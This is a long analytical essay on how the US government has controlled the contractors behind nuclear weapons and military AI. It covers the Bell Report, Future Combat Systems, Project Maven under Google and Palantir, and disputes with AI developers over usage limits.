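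Coded locks later gave civilians back some of the control they had lost. In June 1965 the Johnson administration ordered that nuclear weapons in continental Europe be fitted with permissive action links as soon as practicable. These locks stop anyone without the code from arming a weapon. They make delegation safer, since soldiers can keep the weapons while the power to arm them stays further up the chain of command.

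Today, only the president can order a nuclear strike. *Nuclear Command and Civilian Control*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says this authority solves the problem of civilian control, but considers the solution more precarious than it sounds because presidents may defer to military expertise when they decide. Sole authority gives less control to a president who cannot judge the advice.

### Who ran the laboratories

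The armed forces eventually got the bombs, but the ability to design them stayed in laboratories that contractors ran for the government. During the war the government asked the University of California to operate Los Alamos. The government owned the site, buildings and equipment, and the university supplied the staff and managers, as *Historical perspective* describes. AT&T, the telephone company, ran the Sandia laboratory on the same terms until Lockheed Martin took over in 1993. The National Academies' *Managing for High-Quality Science and Engineering at the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2013) describes a division of labour in which the government defines its needs and pays, while the contractor operates the facilities and works with it on solutions. The arrangement has lasted, and in 2016 the American Physical Society (APS) reported that it covered 16 of the 17 national laboratories.

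The state owned the material, the plants and the secret designs, but the several thousand scientists with the necessary skills worked for contractors. That could have been a serious weakness, but the state could usually change the contractor and keep the staff. In 1948 the University of California, which had never much wanted to run Sandia, asked to be released, and the laboratory continued under AT&T. When new companies took over Los Alamos and Livermore, the other main design laboratory, in 2006 and 2007, about 18,000 former university employees stayed on, according to the University of California. The second example is weaker because the university was also a part-owner of the new companies.

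Replacing the operator was also the main punishment available, and the government was slow to use it. It first put the Los Alamos contract out to bid after 63 years, in response to security lapses and allegations of fraud and mismanagement, according to the Associated Press' *University wins contract to run Los Alamos lab*. The University of California won anyway, by teaming up with the engineering company Bechtel to beat a rival bid from Lockheed Martin and the University of Texas, as the Los Angeles Times' *UC Retains Contract for Los Alamos* reported. In 2014 a barrel of radioactive waste, badly packed by a subcontractor, burst in an underground repository in New Mexico, closing it for about three years. Exchange Monitor describes this as what finally lost the Bechtel-era operator the contract. Physics Today's *UC hangs on to the Los Alamos contract* reports that in 2018 the next contract,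 worth $2.5 billion a year, went to a team of Texas A&M, the research institute Battelle and, once again, the University of California.

The lapses were mostly carelessness and poor management, and none of them looks like deliberate defiance. An overseer can punish such lapses without knowing whether the contractor preferred to cut corners.

People still disagree about how closely the government should watch the laboratories. A commission that Congress set up in 2014 blamed excessive oversight for many of their troubles. POGO, a watchdog group, replied in *Energy Lab Commission Appeals for More Trust, Less Oversight* that the three weapons laboratories had received two-thirds of all financial penalties across the system in twenty years. Those laboratories are also among the largest, which makes the figure less damning. Ambrose (2016), in *DOE Responds to Commission Finding Dysfunctional Relationship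 Between Department and National Labs*, describes the commission's findings as the latest in a long series to call the relationship between the department and the laboratories dysfunctional. Both sides could be right if officials check a great deal of paperwork but still miss dangers such as a badly packed barrel.

### The Bell Report

In his farewell address in January 1961, Eisenhower warned that public policy could become the captive of a "scientific-technological elite". That July, John F. Kennedy asked his budget director, David Bell, to review how the government used research contractors. By then federal research spending had grown from about $100 million a year in the late 1930s to more than $10 billion, and outside institutions did over 80 percent of the work.

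The Bureau of the Budget's *Report to the President on Government Contracting for Research and Development* (1962), known as the Bell Report, argued that the government should continue to rely heavily on contractors. Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, was among those who signed it. The report also argued that control should rest with full-time officials answerable to the president and Congress. The government would therefore have to employ scientists and engineers good enough to weigh specialists' advice, decide what work to commission and at what cost, and judge the results. Without them, according to one account of the 1962 congressional hearings, a contractor's advice would become "de facto technical decision-making".

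They found that this competence was eroding, partly because contractors were hiring the government's best people, who left in part because of low pay and dull work. They recommended higher salaries, more challenging assignments for government laboratories and more authority for the laboratories' directors. They also warned that a series of contracts, each sensible by itself, could together leave the government unable to manage its own research. They added that a firm paid to give technical advice on a system should not then compete to build it.

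The Defense Science Board's *Government In-House Laboratories* (1962), from a panel of outside advisers to the Pentagon, agreed with most of this but warned that supervision could become too tight. Officials who told contractors exactly what to do would drive away the inventive people the government had hired those contractors for. Feaver has the same worry about heavy monitoring. Bell's answer was, in effect, to have overseers who know more.

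The Pentagon began carrying out the recommendations within days, and a 1966 study called Project Hindsight rated the government's laboratories as comparable to industry's. But Acquisition Talk's *Government in-house talent and the Bell Report of 1962* (2021), a blog post on defense procurement, argues that a larger change was working against the laboratories. McNamara's new budgeting system favoured a single design for each need, with little duplication. The Army's technical services and the Navy's bureaus, which had their own engineers and budgets, lost their statutory role in 1962 and 1966 respectively, and the money moved to large programmes meant for contractors. Bell had told Congress that some overlap between government and contractor work was necessary, because officials could only learn which skills to keep by taking part in development. If the post is right, McNamara undermined a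 report he had signed. The post is brief, though, and is better evidence of where the money went than of how much skill the government lost.

### What carries over to AI developers

Bell's main point applies almost unchanged to military AI. A government that cannot judge its contractors' work will end up accepting their decisions, whatever the contract says, so the Pentagon's current ability to test AI models matters as much as its contract terms. The custody dispute also shows that formal authority does not guarantee practical control, since the commission still had legal custody of the bombs when it could no longer look after them without the military.

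A developer that hosts and updates its own model can argue, as Bradbury did, that a complicated system is safest with the people who understand it. The armed forces overcame his objection by practising on real bombs for a few years, but officers who can reach a model only through the developer's servers have much less to practise on.

Government ownership does not carry over to AI. If the University of California had stopped running Los Alamos, the government would still have had the laboratory, the plutonium, the designs and probably most of the staff. If an AI developer ends its contract, it keeps the model's weights (the numbers learned in training that make the model work), the engineers and usually the computers. Congress could claim so much in 1946 because the government had paid for nearly all of it during the war and no commercial nuclear industry existed. To do the same now, it would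 have to buy or seize privately funded businesses that mostly serve civilians.

The other difference is who the customers are. In the Bell Report's figures for 1958, military sales ranged from 5 percent of company revenue at General Motors to 99.2 percent at the aircraft maker Martin. The firms with the scarcest military knowledge were generally near Martin's end of the range and had almost no other customers. General Motors could have survived without Pentagon contracts, but what it sold the military was mostly production engineering, which the government could judge more easily. An AI developer such as Anthropic has knowledge as scarce as Martin's and depends on the Pentagon even less than General Motors did.

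Usage limits trained into a model resemble the coded locks on nuclear weapons because both prevent an action without relying on anyone's obedience. The government decided who held the codes to the locks, but the developer of a commercial model sets its limits, and an officer blocked by one has to ask the company to change it.

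## Autonomous weapons in the United States from the 1990s to the early 2020s

Congress never passed an equivalent of the Atomic Energy Act for autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human intervention once switched on. Private companies came to lead the technology, and the government kept changing how it dealt with them. In *The competence–control trade-off in military AI innovation*, Johansen and Kruck (2025) count four approaches in about thirty years and try to explain why each gave way to the next.

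Three common views of security policy would not have predicted this. If governments always prefer direct command, Washington would have built and kept its own expertise. If they defer to markets, it would have regulated lightly throughout. If institutions are hard to change, it would have kept its original approach.

### Competence and control

Johansen and Kruck build on a general theory of how governments work through intermediaries, which the political scientist Kenneth Abbott and colleagues set out in *Competence versus control* (2020). Abbott and colleagues think the intermediary's power is a deeper problem than the gap in knowledge that principal-agent theory stresses. An able intermediary produces things the government needs and can cause trouble by withholding them, which gives it leverage even over a government that sees everything it does. Tight supervision reduces the leverage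 but also constrains the intermediary, so the government gets less of the ability it needs. This is the competence–control trade-off, which Rittberger (2024) applies to European regulators in *The competence‐control dilemma and the institutional design of European Union agencies*.

In the formula for shirking, leverage lowers s, the chance of punishment, but the formula has no term for the damage that supervision does to the work. Expert overseers of the kind the Bell Report recommended should reduce that damage but won't eliminate it.

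Johansen and Kruck say that a state controls military innovation when it prevents both shirking and slippage. They define shirking as poor effort, such as a contractor assigning its weakest engineers to a drone programme. Slippage means developing or using a technology in ways the government does not want, including letting it reach a rival state. Feaver uses "shirking" for both. Separating them helps because a company can do excellent work for the Pentagon and still sell the same product to China. Tests and payment by results can deter poor effort, but preventing the sale requires export rules and security checks.

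### Four modes of control

A government can control companies by threatening them with sanctions or by giving them reasons to cooperate. It can also spend its money on expertise of its own, or buy from companies and steer them with rules. Combining these two choices gives four modes:

- **Collaborative capacity-building:** the state pools its expertise with that of private firms and expects them to behave because they want the cooperation to continue.
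- **Soft regulation:** the state encourages voluntary guidelines, writes few and flexible contract terms, and does little to enforce them.
- **Centralised capacity-building:** the state builds enough expertise of its own to make the firms dispensable.
- **Hard regulation:** the state relies on firms but binds them with precise obligations, monitors them and punishes breaches.

Johansen and Kruck argue that two conditions determine the choice. When technology changes fast, officials cannot keep up with private experts, so they let the firms work with less interference. When a rival power is catching up and looks hostile, officials want more control over the firms. The dates in the table show when Johansen and Kruck think each mode prevailed in the United States.

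| | Moderate geopolitical competition | Strong geopolitical competition |
|---|---|---|
| **Moderate technological change** | Collaborative capacity-building (1990s) | Centralised capacity-building (mid to late 2010s) |
| **Strong technological change** | Soft regulation (2000s to mid-2010s) | Hard regulation (early 2020s) |

Hard regulation is a compromise for governments that want both the firms' ability and control over the firms. It gives the state less control than doing the work itself, but lets it keep more of the firms' ability. Because no mode gives officials everything they want, Johansen and Kruck expect them to be dissatisfied with each one and to keep reforming.

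### Measuring the two conditions

They tested the theory by process tracing, following a sequence of decisions and searching official documents for signs that the proposed cause was at work. They chose the United States as a typical case because it has strong reasons to want both the abilities of private firms and state control. They said in advance that they would consider the theory falsified if the conditions and the modes did not match over time.

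They assessed geopolitical competition by comparing American and Chinese military spending and looking at how US officials described China's intentions. They assessed technological change using the number of AI patents worldwide, the computing power used to train models, and reports of breakthroughs.

| Period | Geopolitical competition | Technological change |
|---|---|---|
| 1990s | The US outspends China about 13 to 1 | AI research is coming out of a slump |
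| 2000s to mid-2010s | The ratio is about 7 to 1 in 2010, and officials see China mainly as an economic competitor | Yearly AI patents almost triple from 2000 to 2010, and training compute doubles every 18 to 24 months |
| Mid to late 2010s | The ratio falls to 3.7 to 1 by 2015, and officials fear a new arms race | Patents level off and dip around 2016 |
| Early 2020s | The ratio has barely moved, but officials see China as a threat to the US homeland | Patents rise 62.7 percent from 2021 to 2022, and training compute doubles every 3.4 months |

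In the 1990s the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, developed AI together with universities and companies. Its Strategic Computing Initiative, which ran from 1983 to 1993, aimed at artificial general intelligence and fell far short. Another joint project, a small weapon meant to circle an area and attack targets it found by itself, also failed. The Strategic Computing Initiative fits the theory less well than it seems to, because DARPA started it during the Cold War, when the theory would predict a more centralised approach given the intense rivalry with the Soviet Union.

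In the next decade DARPA had more success with a less direct approach, offering prizes between 2004 and 2007 for vehicles that could drive themselves over difficult ground. The contests showed that this was possible, and car and software companies then took over the field, so the government lost its lead in a technology it had started. Meanwhile, the American drone fleet grew forty-fold from 2002 to 2010, which increased military interest in autonomy. Companies mostly wrote their own rules for AI. For example, Google set up an internal ethics board when it bought the AI company DeepMind in 2014.

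### Future Combat Systems

The worst failure of this period was the Army's Future Combat Systems programme. The Army wanted to replace most of its combat vehicles with a family of crewed and robotic ones, linked by a new information network. Starting in 2003, it allowed about five and a half years for development, less time than a single weapon usually takes. *Defense Acquisitions* (2007), an audit by the Government Accountability Office, which examines federal spending for Congress, put the total cost at $163 billion or more.

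Army leaders did not think their own staff could manage the new system. The Army knew about tanks, but software would control an estimated 95 percent of the system's performance, and the Pentagon had cut its civilian workforce by 38 percent between 1989 and 2002. So the Army hired Boeing as "lead systems integrator", to help define what the Army should buy and to develop it. On the team responsible for the network, Boeing and its partner had 28 people for every one from the Army. On the crewed vehicles, which the Army understood better, the ratio was about 15 to 1. Both ratios understate the imbalance because they count other hired contractors as Army staff.

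The Army called this a partnership. It gave officials a veto over the choice of subcontractors, which they rarely have, and let them settle problems without waiting months for a formal review. But working so closely with Boeing weakened each of the Army's usual means of holding a supplier to account.

The Army and Boeing refined the requirements together. When new armour proved less effective than hoped, the Army raised the vehicles' weight limit from 24 tons to as much as 29 and gave up on carrying them in its preferred transport aircraft. That may have been good engineering, but it is hard for a customer to hold a supplier to requirements that the two keep revising together. Boeing also jointly led the organisation that tested the system, and some Army testers doubted that they could work independently.

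Punishing Boeing was also difficult. The $17.5 billion contract included fees of up to $2.3 billion, and Boeing could earn over 80 percent of them by a design review planned for 2011, before anyone had demonstrated the finished prototypes working together. The contract required Boeing's best efforts and did not hold the company responsible if the system fell short. RAND's *Lessons from the Army’s Future Combat Systems Program* (2012), which the Army commissioned afterwards, found that withholding fees was hard because the Army shared in so many decisions that Boeing could always blame something the government had done. In the formula, d and e had become close in value, since the Army could not separate Boeing's mistakes from its own.

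Civilian leaders could have provided a more detached view. The Pentagon's acquisition chief approved the programme in 2003, even though its technology was too immature to meet the department's own standards, and promised a further review after 18 months that never took place. The defense secretary's office also let the Army use its own cost estimates when the independent ones were significantly higher. By then the programme had become nearly synonymous with the Army's future, so most of what civilians heard about it came from the Army and Boeing, which both wanted it to continue. Johansen and Kruck treat "the state" as a single actor, which hides the fact that Boeing escaped civilian control partly because the Army, the civilians' own agent, had taken its side.

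*Defense Acquisitions*, GAO's testimony to a Senate subcommittee (Francis, 2009), reported that by the plan's sixth year the software estimate had grown from 33 million lines of code to more than 114 million. The Army had used about 60 percent of its development money and time but had only reached a preliminary design. In April 2009 the defense secretary, Robert Gates, announced that he would cancel the vehicles, saying that their designs ignored the lessons of Iraq and Afghanistan and that the fee structure gave the government little leverage over costs. The programme had cost an estimated $18 billion, according to DefenceTalk's *Army ground force modernization plans*.

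This doesn't mean that Boeing shirked its work. Francis mainly blamed a plan that nobody could have carried out with the time and money available. RAND found that the Army had too few analysts to test the plan's assumptions, and that senior leaders did not listen to those it had. The Army's ignorance therefore harmed the program before Boeing had written any code. RAND recommended that in any future partnership of this kind the Army keep a strong ability of its own to judge the firm's performance, much as the Bell Report had fifty years earlier.

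Johansen and Kruck classify the programme as soft regulation. By their own definitions it looks more like collaborative capacity-building, since the Army and Boeing pooled their staff and made decisions together. The contract was not especially soft by the end either, because congressional pressure had led the Army to replace a flexible agreement with one under the ordinary procurement rules. The programme's failure is good evidence that a government without expertise cannot supervise a partner, but weaker evidence about the effects of light regulation.

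### The Joint Artificial Intelligence Center

In 2014 the Pentagon announced the Third Offset Strategy, a plan to stay ahead of China and other rivals through new technology. The Pentagon's own research agencies received most of the additional money. The results were disappointing. The Navy, for example, set out to build a partly autonomous combat drone for aircraft carriers, but changed the requirements so often that it ended up with a drone for refuelling other aircraft.

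The most prominent new body was the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, which the Pentagon set up in June 2018 to get AI into military use. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025), the center was to coordinate every Pentagon AI project worth more than $15 million a year. Its first large initiatives included work on disaster relief, soldiers' health, administration and predicting when equipment would need repair.

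None of those initiatives involved weapons, so we can learn little from the center about how the government controlled the makers of autonomous ones. The center also came nowhere near making private firms dispensable, which is the purpose of building capacity centrally. It mostly coordinated other people's projects, whereas the Atomic Energy Commission had owned the plants, the material and the designs. During the same years, the Pentagon relied on Google and then other companies for Project Maven, its effort to analyse drone footage with AI.

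Johansen and Kruck list later complaints that the military's staff lacked expertise, private firms outbid it for talent, the new bodies had vague or narrow mandates, and a procurement system made for hardware handled software badly. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why DoD’s New Approach to Data and Artificial Intelligence* was more favorable, describing the center as a symbol of commitment that had put AI on the Pentagon's agenda.

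In December 2021 the deputy defense secretary, Kathleen Hicks, ordered an office to replace the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, under a chief digital and AI officer who would report directly to her. Martell (2023), who then held that post, told Congress that the office combined the center with three other organisations. The office was soon short of money because Congress had not passed a full defense budget. Defense News' *Pentagon AI office must cannibalize to keep operating, Martell says* (2024) reported that he was cutting some projects to keep others running.

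### The turn to hard regulation

By the early 2020s the government was spending more on AI contractors and writing more rules for the industry. It banned the export of advanced AI chips to China, over the objections of American producers. The Defense Innovation Unit, which connects the Pentagon with commercial technology firms, drew up a list of vetted drones for military buyers. Officials tightened testing of autonomous systems and stopped government agencies from buying drones made in hostile countries, a measure aimed mainly at the Chinese manufacturer DJI.

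Most of these measures address slippage by stopping technology from reaching China or Chinese equipment from collecting American data. Apart from the testing rules, they do little to show whether an American supplier is doing good work. Johansen and Kruck also count the Defense Innovation Unit's new power to sign "other transaction" agreements, though this seems to loosen control, since such agreements exist to spare companies the usual procurement rules. The Army's first agreement with Boeing was of this type.

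### Other explanations

Johansen and Kruck consider three rival accounts. One is that military AI is a young field with few entrenched interests, so frequent change needs no special explanation. They accept that this made reform easier, but say it does not explain why the reforms went in different directions.

Another possible explanation is party politics, but a simple partisan theory fits the record poorly. The Republican George W. Bush favoured light regulation, and the Democrat Barack Obama continued it in his first term. The move towards state capacity began in Obama's second term and peaked under Donald Trump, whose party is usually thought to distrust big government. Particular officials may still have influenced policy. The government's ban on drones from hostile countries, which counts as evidence for hard regulation under Joe Biden, rests on an order that Trump signed in January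 2021.

The last explanation is that companies lobby for rules that protect them from foreign competitors. American drone makers benefited from the restrictions on DJI, but the chip ban hurt American producers, and American AI firms needed little protection because they kept their lead.

Johansen and Kruck do not test the simpler possibility that officials drop whatever has just failed. Each phase ended with disappointing projects, and the next corrected the most obvious fault. After a partnership the Army could not supervise, building expertise inside the government was a natural thing to try, with or without competition from China. Johansen and Kruck's theory includes dissatisfaction, but four phases are too few to show how much the two outside conditions add to it.

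### How far the evidence goes

Each of the four phases has a different one of the four combinations of conditions, so the study cannot show that the same conditions would lead to the same mode again. Because it covers only the United States, it also cannot show whether other countries would respond in the same way. Johansen and Kruck acknowledge that their choice of case limits how far the findings generalise, and suggest India, Israel, Britain and China as further tests.

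The boundaries between phases are also unclear. The study's evidence for soft regulation includes Google's 2018 AI principles and ethical guidelines that the Pentagon's advisers drafted with AI companies in 2019, but it assigns both years to centralised capacity-building. Its evidence for centralised capacity-building includes a 2012 Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons, which is a set of rules and falls in the years of soft regulation. Johansen and Kruck say that modes overlap and that they identify the one that prevailed. But without a way to weigh one institution against another, it would be hard to refute someone who placed the boundaries a few years earlier or later.

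The measure of technological change has a more serious problem. The theory depends on a lull in the mid to late 2010s, and patents do level off then. But the study's 3.4-month doubling time for the early 2020s comes from a 2018 OpenAI analysis of the largest training runs since 2012. By that measure, change was already fast during the supposed lull, so the theory would have predicted hard regulation several years too early.

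The study measures geopolitical competition partly by what officials said about China. Officials who want more control over technology have a reason to describe China as a threat, so their speeches may result from the policy as well as point to its cause. The spending ratio avoids this problem, but the study sets no threshold for strong competition.

The broad pattern still seems right. The US government swung between trusting companies and trying to do without them, and neither approach satisfied it for long. The trade-off explains these shifts better than the table explains their timing.

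### Whether hard regulation describes 2025 and 2026

Both conditions have remained strong, so the theory predicts that hard regulation will continue. Some events fit this prediction. The Pentagon imposed a binding obligation backed by a sanction when it demanded that developers accept "any lawful use" terms and punished Anthropic for refusing by designating it a supply chain risk.

The obligation is unusual because the Pentagon wanted a company to remove limits on what the government does, while regulators normally limit what companies do. An "any lawful use" term does not by itself specify how reliable a model must be or who may test it.

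Anthropic openly declined to supply its model for certain uses. This refusal fits neither of the study's two ways of losing control, in which a firm either shirks its work or passes its technology to a rival. Johansen and Kruck say that states ultimately seek reliable access to security technology while denying it to rivals. A government can lose that access through a plain refusal as easily as through shirking, so their categories need a third for firms that refuse.

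Hard regulation also requires monitoring, but the Pentagon has been moving away from it. In August 2025 it placed the chief digital and AI officer under the official in charge of research and engineering, which the Congressional Research Service calls an effective demotion. Supporters said the move would bring AI research closer to military use. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, said it signaled to the force that AI "isn't a priority". DefenseScoop's *Pentagon’s AI office eliminates CTO directorate in pursuit of ‘efficiencies’* reported that the AI office had also abolished its technology directorate, and that it was unclear where the staff and their work had gone.

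A department that depends on private firms for AI expertise can still impose heavy penalties, but it will detect some offences much more easily than others. A public refusal is obvious, whereas it may take months of expert testing to show that a model performs poorly at lawful tasks. Penalties will therefore tend to fall on companies that state their limits openly rather than on those that accept every term and deliver less than they promised.

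## Project Maven from Google to Palantir

Google withdrew from Project Maven, a military AI programme, in 2018 after its staff objected, and the Pentagon could do little except find other suppliers. Every American combatant command (the joint headquarters that run military operations) now uses software that came from it. The programme's present supplier, Palantir, would be much harder to replace than Google was.

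### Google and the drone video

Robert Work, then deputy defense secretary, started Project Maven in April 2017 because the military was collecting far more drone video than its analysts could watch. His founding memo, *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017), assigned a small team to supply algorithms to find and classify objects in the footage, beginning with the campaign against the Islamic State. The team was to work in 90-day sprints and update him every month. The team began with 38 classes of object, according to a Pentagon article from that year.

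Officials said publicly that Maven had nothing to do with targeting. But in *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare*, the reporter Katrina Manson, who has written a book on the programme, writes that Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran it, and his backers intended from the outset to use AI to help target people and objects.

Cukor wanted Google more than any other company. Manson told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that Cukor got nowhere with Google's AI laboratories, DeepMind and Google Brain, but that its cloud business was looking for customers. The cloud business signed an 18-month contract in September 2017. Google supplied algorithms to examine the video, and Cukor hoped it would also build a map display, a kind of Google Earth for war.

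Most Google employees learned of the work in March 2018, when the news site Gizmodo reported it. Engadget's *Google reportedly won’t renew its controversial military AI contract* (2018) reports that Google described the contract as "non-offensive" because the software only flagged images for people to review. About 4,000 employees signed a letter saying that "Google should not be in the business of war" (Castelino, *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons*, 2018). They also wanted a published policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology, and about a dozen of them resigned.

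On 1 June Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff that the contract would end in March 2019 with no follow-on contract, according to Fortune's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018). Google also promised not to use its AI for weapons or surveillance, but dropped that promise in 2025. In Feaver's terms, Google did not shirk, because it kept working until the contract ended.

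### What the exit cost

Wildeford calls the damage to the Pentagon "real and lasting", because analysts lost tools they had been promised and programmes had to start again. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) reviews evidence from Manson that suggests a smaller loss. Google's algorithms supported operations in Afghanistan until the contract ended, and the Maven team then kept using them while another company maintained them. Microsoft and Amazon were willing to take Google's place. Maven's software reached more than 60 sites in 2018, the year of the protest.

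The early software was also poor. Special operators in Somalia disconnected the first version because they found it useless, and even after improvements, more than half of its detections were wrong. In 2021, a mistaken American drone strike in Kabul killed ten Afghan civilians, and one Maven team member has blamed their deaths on the delay that Google caused. Maven played no part in that strike, and nobody can know whether earlier or better-funded software would have spotted the civilians in time.

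The company that took over Google's algorithms stopped the work in early 2020 because Apple had bought the company. This time the Pentagon lost its supplier without a petition or public argument. A government that worries only about employee protests will overlook more ordinary reasons for a company to leave, such as an acquisition.

Leaving Project Maven cost Google a small contract and, in hindsight, a much larger business, because another company built the map display that Cukor had wanted. At the time, keeping the contract looked more expensive, and Greene told staff that the backlash had been bad for the company. Sharon Weinberger, who wrote a book on big technology firms and war, argues in the podcast *The Pentagon-Silicon Complex and the Rise of the Neo-Primes* (2026) that money did more than ideology to separate the technology industry from the military. Google's later conduct fits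 her view. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that hundreds of employees opposed a new Pentagon contract in 2026 but appeared to have limited leverage.

### Palantir's software

Cukor took his idea for a display to Palantir, whose software he had used in Afghanistan. Palantir had sued the Army in 2016 to win business and, by Manson's account, was on its way out of the Pentagon. Over about six months it beat several rivals with a prototype that became the Maven Smart System. Some people accused Cukor of favouring the company. He denies it, and Manson understands that no inquiry upheld the charge.

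In *Evaluation of Contract Monitoring and Management for Project Maven* (2022), the Pentagon's inspector general found that the Maven team had properly monitored the suppliers under review, which did not include Palantir. But the team had not written its methods down, so the knowledge could be lost when people changed jobs. The chief of Project Maven was also the technical monitor on every contract in the review, so a man who badly wanted the programme to succeed was judging the suppliers' work, although Army contracting officials shared the job.

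The software takes a user from raw data to a strike in roughly these steps, as CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes them:

1. It collects data from drones, satellites, radar, intercepted signals and documents. Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, connected it to 179 sources in 2024.
2. Computer-vision models search the images and draw a yellow box around each possible target.
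3. The software places these detections on a single map, along with friendly forces and civilian populations.
4. A person checks the label and selects a target.
5. An algorithm suggests and ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could hit it, using factors such as time, distance and fuel.
6. The user chooses one, orders the strike and watches the result on the same screen.

Large language models, added later, let users question the data in ordinary English, find patterns across thousands of detections and draft possible courses of action. Klare (2026) writes in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that Claude also lets commanders generate lists of targets by type, rank them by importance and get new lists after each round of strikes.

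People still make the final decision to strike, but they do less of the work leading up to it. In reporting from 2023 and 2024, Manson found six points in the military's decision cycle where a human took part, and computers were taking over at three of them. One officer described rapidly agreeing with the algorithm: "Accept. Accept. Accept."

The speed also limits what civilians can supervise. In Kosovo, civilian leaders picked some of the bombing targets. An official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images, told Manson that computer vision had raised the number of targets the United States could hit in a day from under 100 to 1,000, and that language models had raised it to 5,000. No defense secretary could review that many, so civilians now have to exercise control earlier, through the rules and the design of the software.

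### Users and contracts

Maven had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. CSIS estimates that it had roughly 80,000 a year later, based on Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months. NATO bought its own version in 2025. In September 2026 Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems and was expanding into logistics, readiness and budgeting, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026).

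The most the Pentagon may spend under Palantir's Maven contract passed $1 billion in May 2025. In March 2026 Steve Feinberg, the deputy defense secretary, ordered that the Maven Smart System become a program of record, with its own place in the defense budget. The Pentagon then asked Congress for $2.3 billion in the 2027 budget for Maven and a related system, the Joint Fires Network. Taxpayers funded Maven's development, but Toh and Mullins write that Palantir owns the platform and licenses it to the military.

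### The war with Iran

Operation Epic Fury, the American air campaign against Iran, began on 28 February 2026. In March Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that his forces were using "a variety of advanced AI tools" to sift data, without naming any. In May, Stanley said that the operation had used Maven to conduct strikes on 13,000 targets in 38 days, as Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* reported. The Pentagon disclosed that Maven's classified use rose by 89 percent from one month to the next, but it declined to give examples of what the software did. Officials have not confirmed how much of the targeting depended on Maven.

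The evidence about Claude is weaker. Palantir announced in 2024 that it would bring Claude to classified networks, and its chief executive, Alex Karp, said in March 2026 that Palantir's products were integrated with Anthropic's. But the claim that American forces used Claude in the strikes on Iran comes from the press. *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Central Command used it for "intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle scenarios". Two unnamed sources told CBS News that forces had used it in the opening attack and were still using it. On the record, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, confirmed only more general uses, such as combining documents and improving logistics (CBS News, *Anthropic's Claude AI being used in Iran war by U.S. military*).

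*AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) states as fact that Claude helped generate and rank about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, but its source is a Washington Post report. Claude was probably in use, since several outlets have reported it, but a strike on 1,000 targets doesn't mean that a language model chose them.

In a court statement in June, Stanley later credited a different model, saying that xAI's Grok had helped forces deploy more than 2,000 munitions against 2,000 targets in the first four days, but he did not explain how (C4ISRNET, 2026). CSIS, by contrast, wrote that Anthropic's models had supplied Maven's language abilities up to then, and that it was unclear whether other companies' models would be added. Stanley had a reason to stress Grok's importance, because the government was trying to stop a pollution lawsuit against the power plant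 that supplies xAI's data centers.

It is also unclear whether AI contributed to the worst known mistake of the campaign, a strike on a school in Minab that killed more than 170 people, mostly children. Klare's summary of a preliminary military assessment mentions both outdated maps and an AI-generated target list. Officials told The New York Times that human error was the more likely cause.

### Firms that can leave and firms that cannot be replaced

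Google's exit shows that Congress and the president can decide that the armed forces should have a technology, but under an ordinary contract they cannot make a company's engineers keep building it. In the earlier worked example, an honest firm gains only 0.5 by staying, so a staff revolt that lowers its payoff by more than that would make it leave. The usual answer is to have other suppliers ready, as the Pentagon more or less did in 2018.

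Palantir creates the opposite difficulty, because it would be hard to dismiss. The military would have to replace the map, the data connections and the working habits of tens of thousands of people, with the older systems already gone. Officials can still withhold money or refuse to expand the contract, but ending it, the most serious penalty, would hurt the armed forces at least as much as the company. This does not mean that Palantir has abused its position, and it may want much the same things as the officials who hired it. Their interests differ most obviously on price and on how easily a rival could take over.

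Anthropic's case suggests that the government's dependence on a firm delays punishment more than it prevents it. Hours before the strikes on Iran, Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude, but he gave them six months to do so, and forces reportedly kept using it. According to Fortune, Michael said the Pentagon's reliance on Claude had come as a shock. He has since promised that it will never again be "single-threaded" on one model. Feinberg's order did roughly the opposite for the platform the models run on, which Palantir supplies. Palantir says its software works with many models, which makes the model developers easier to replace, but not Palantir itself.

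The Pentagon's dependence on a supplier can also shield that company from legal challenges by outsiders. The NAACP, a civil rights group, sued over xAI's power plant to enforce pollution law, not to challenge Grok's military work. Government lawyers asked the court to dismiss the case, partly on the grounds that Grok was one of only three models able to support critical missions across secret and top-secret networks, Gizmodo reported.

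### Buying and building

Toh and Mullins see Maven as the latest result of a long retreat by the state. During the Second World War, officials told industry what to make and on what terms. From the late 1970s, the government handed more development to companies and gave up much of its own ability to build and maintain weapons, expecting competition to make them cheaper and better. After the Cold War the industry shrank to a few large firms, and costs did not fall. On this view, the Pentagon should have asked whether to outsource this work at all when Google left, but it looked for another company instead. Toh and Mullins want the government to rebuild its own expertise, starting with the data used to train military AI, and to accept that this will be slower and more expensive at first.

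Stanley defends the opposite policy. He told the September conference that the Pentagon is "a commercial-first organization" and that paying for a licence gives it a product that keeps improving without its having to do the development. His best evidence is Maven's results in exercises in 2023 and 2024, when an Army corps using it matched the performance of the targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000.

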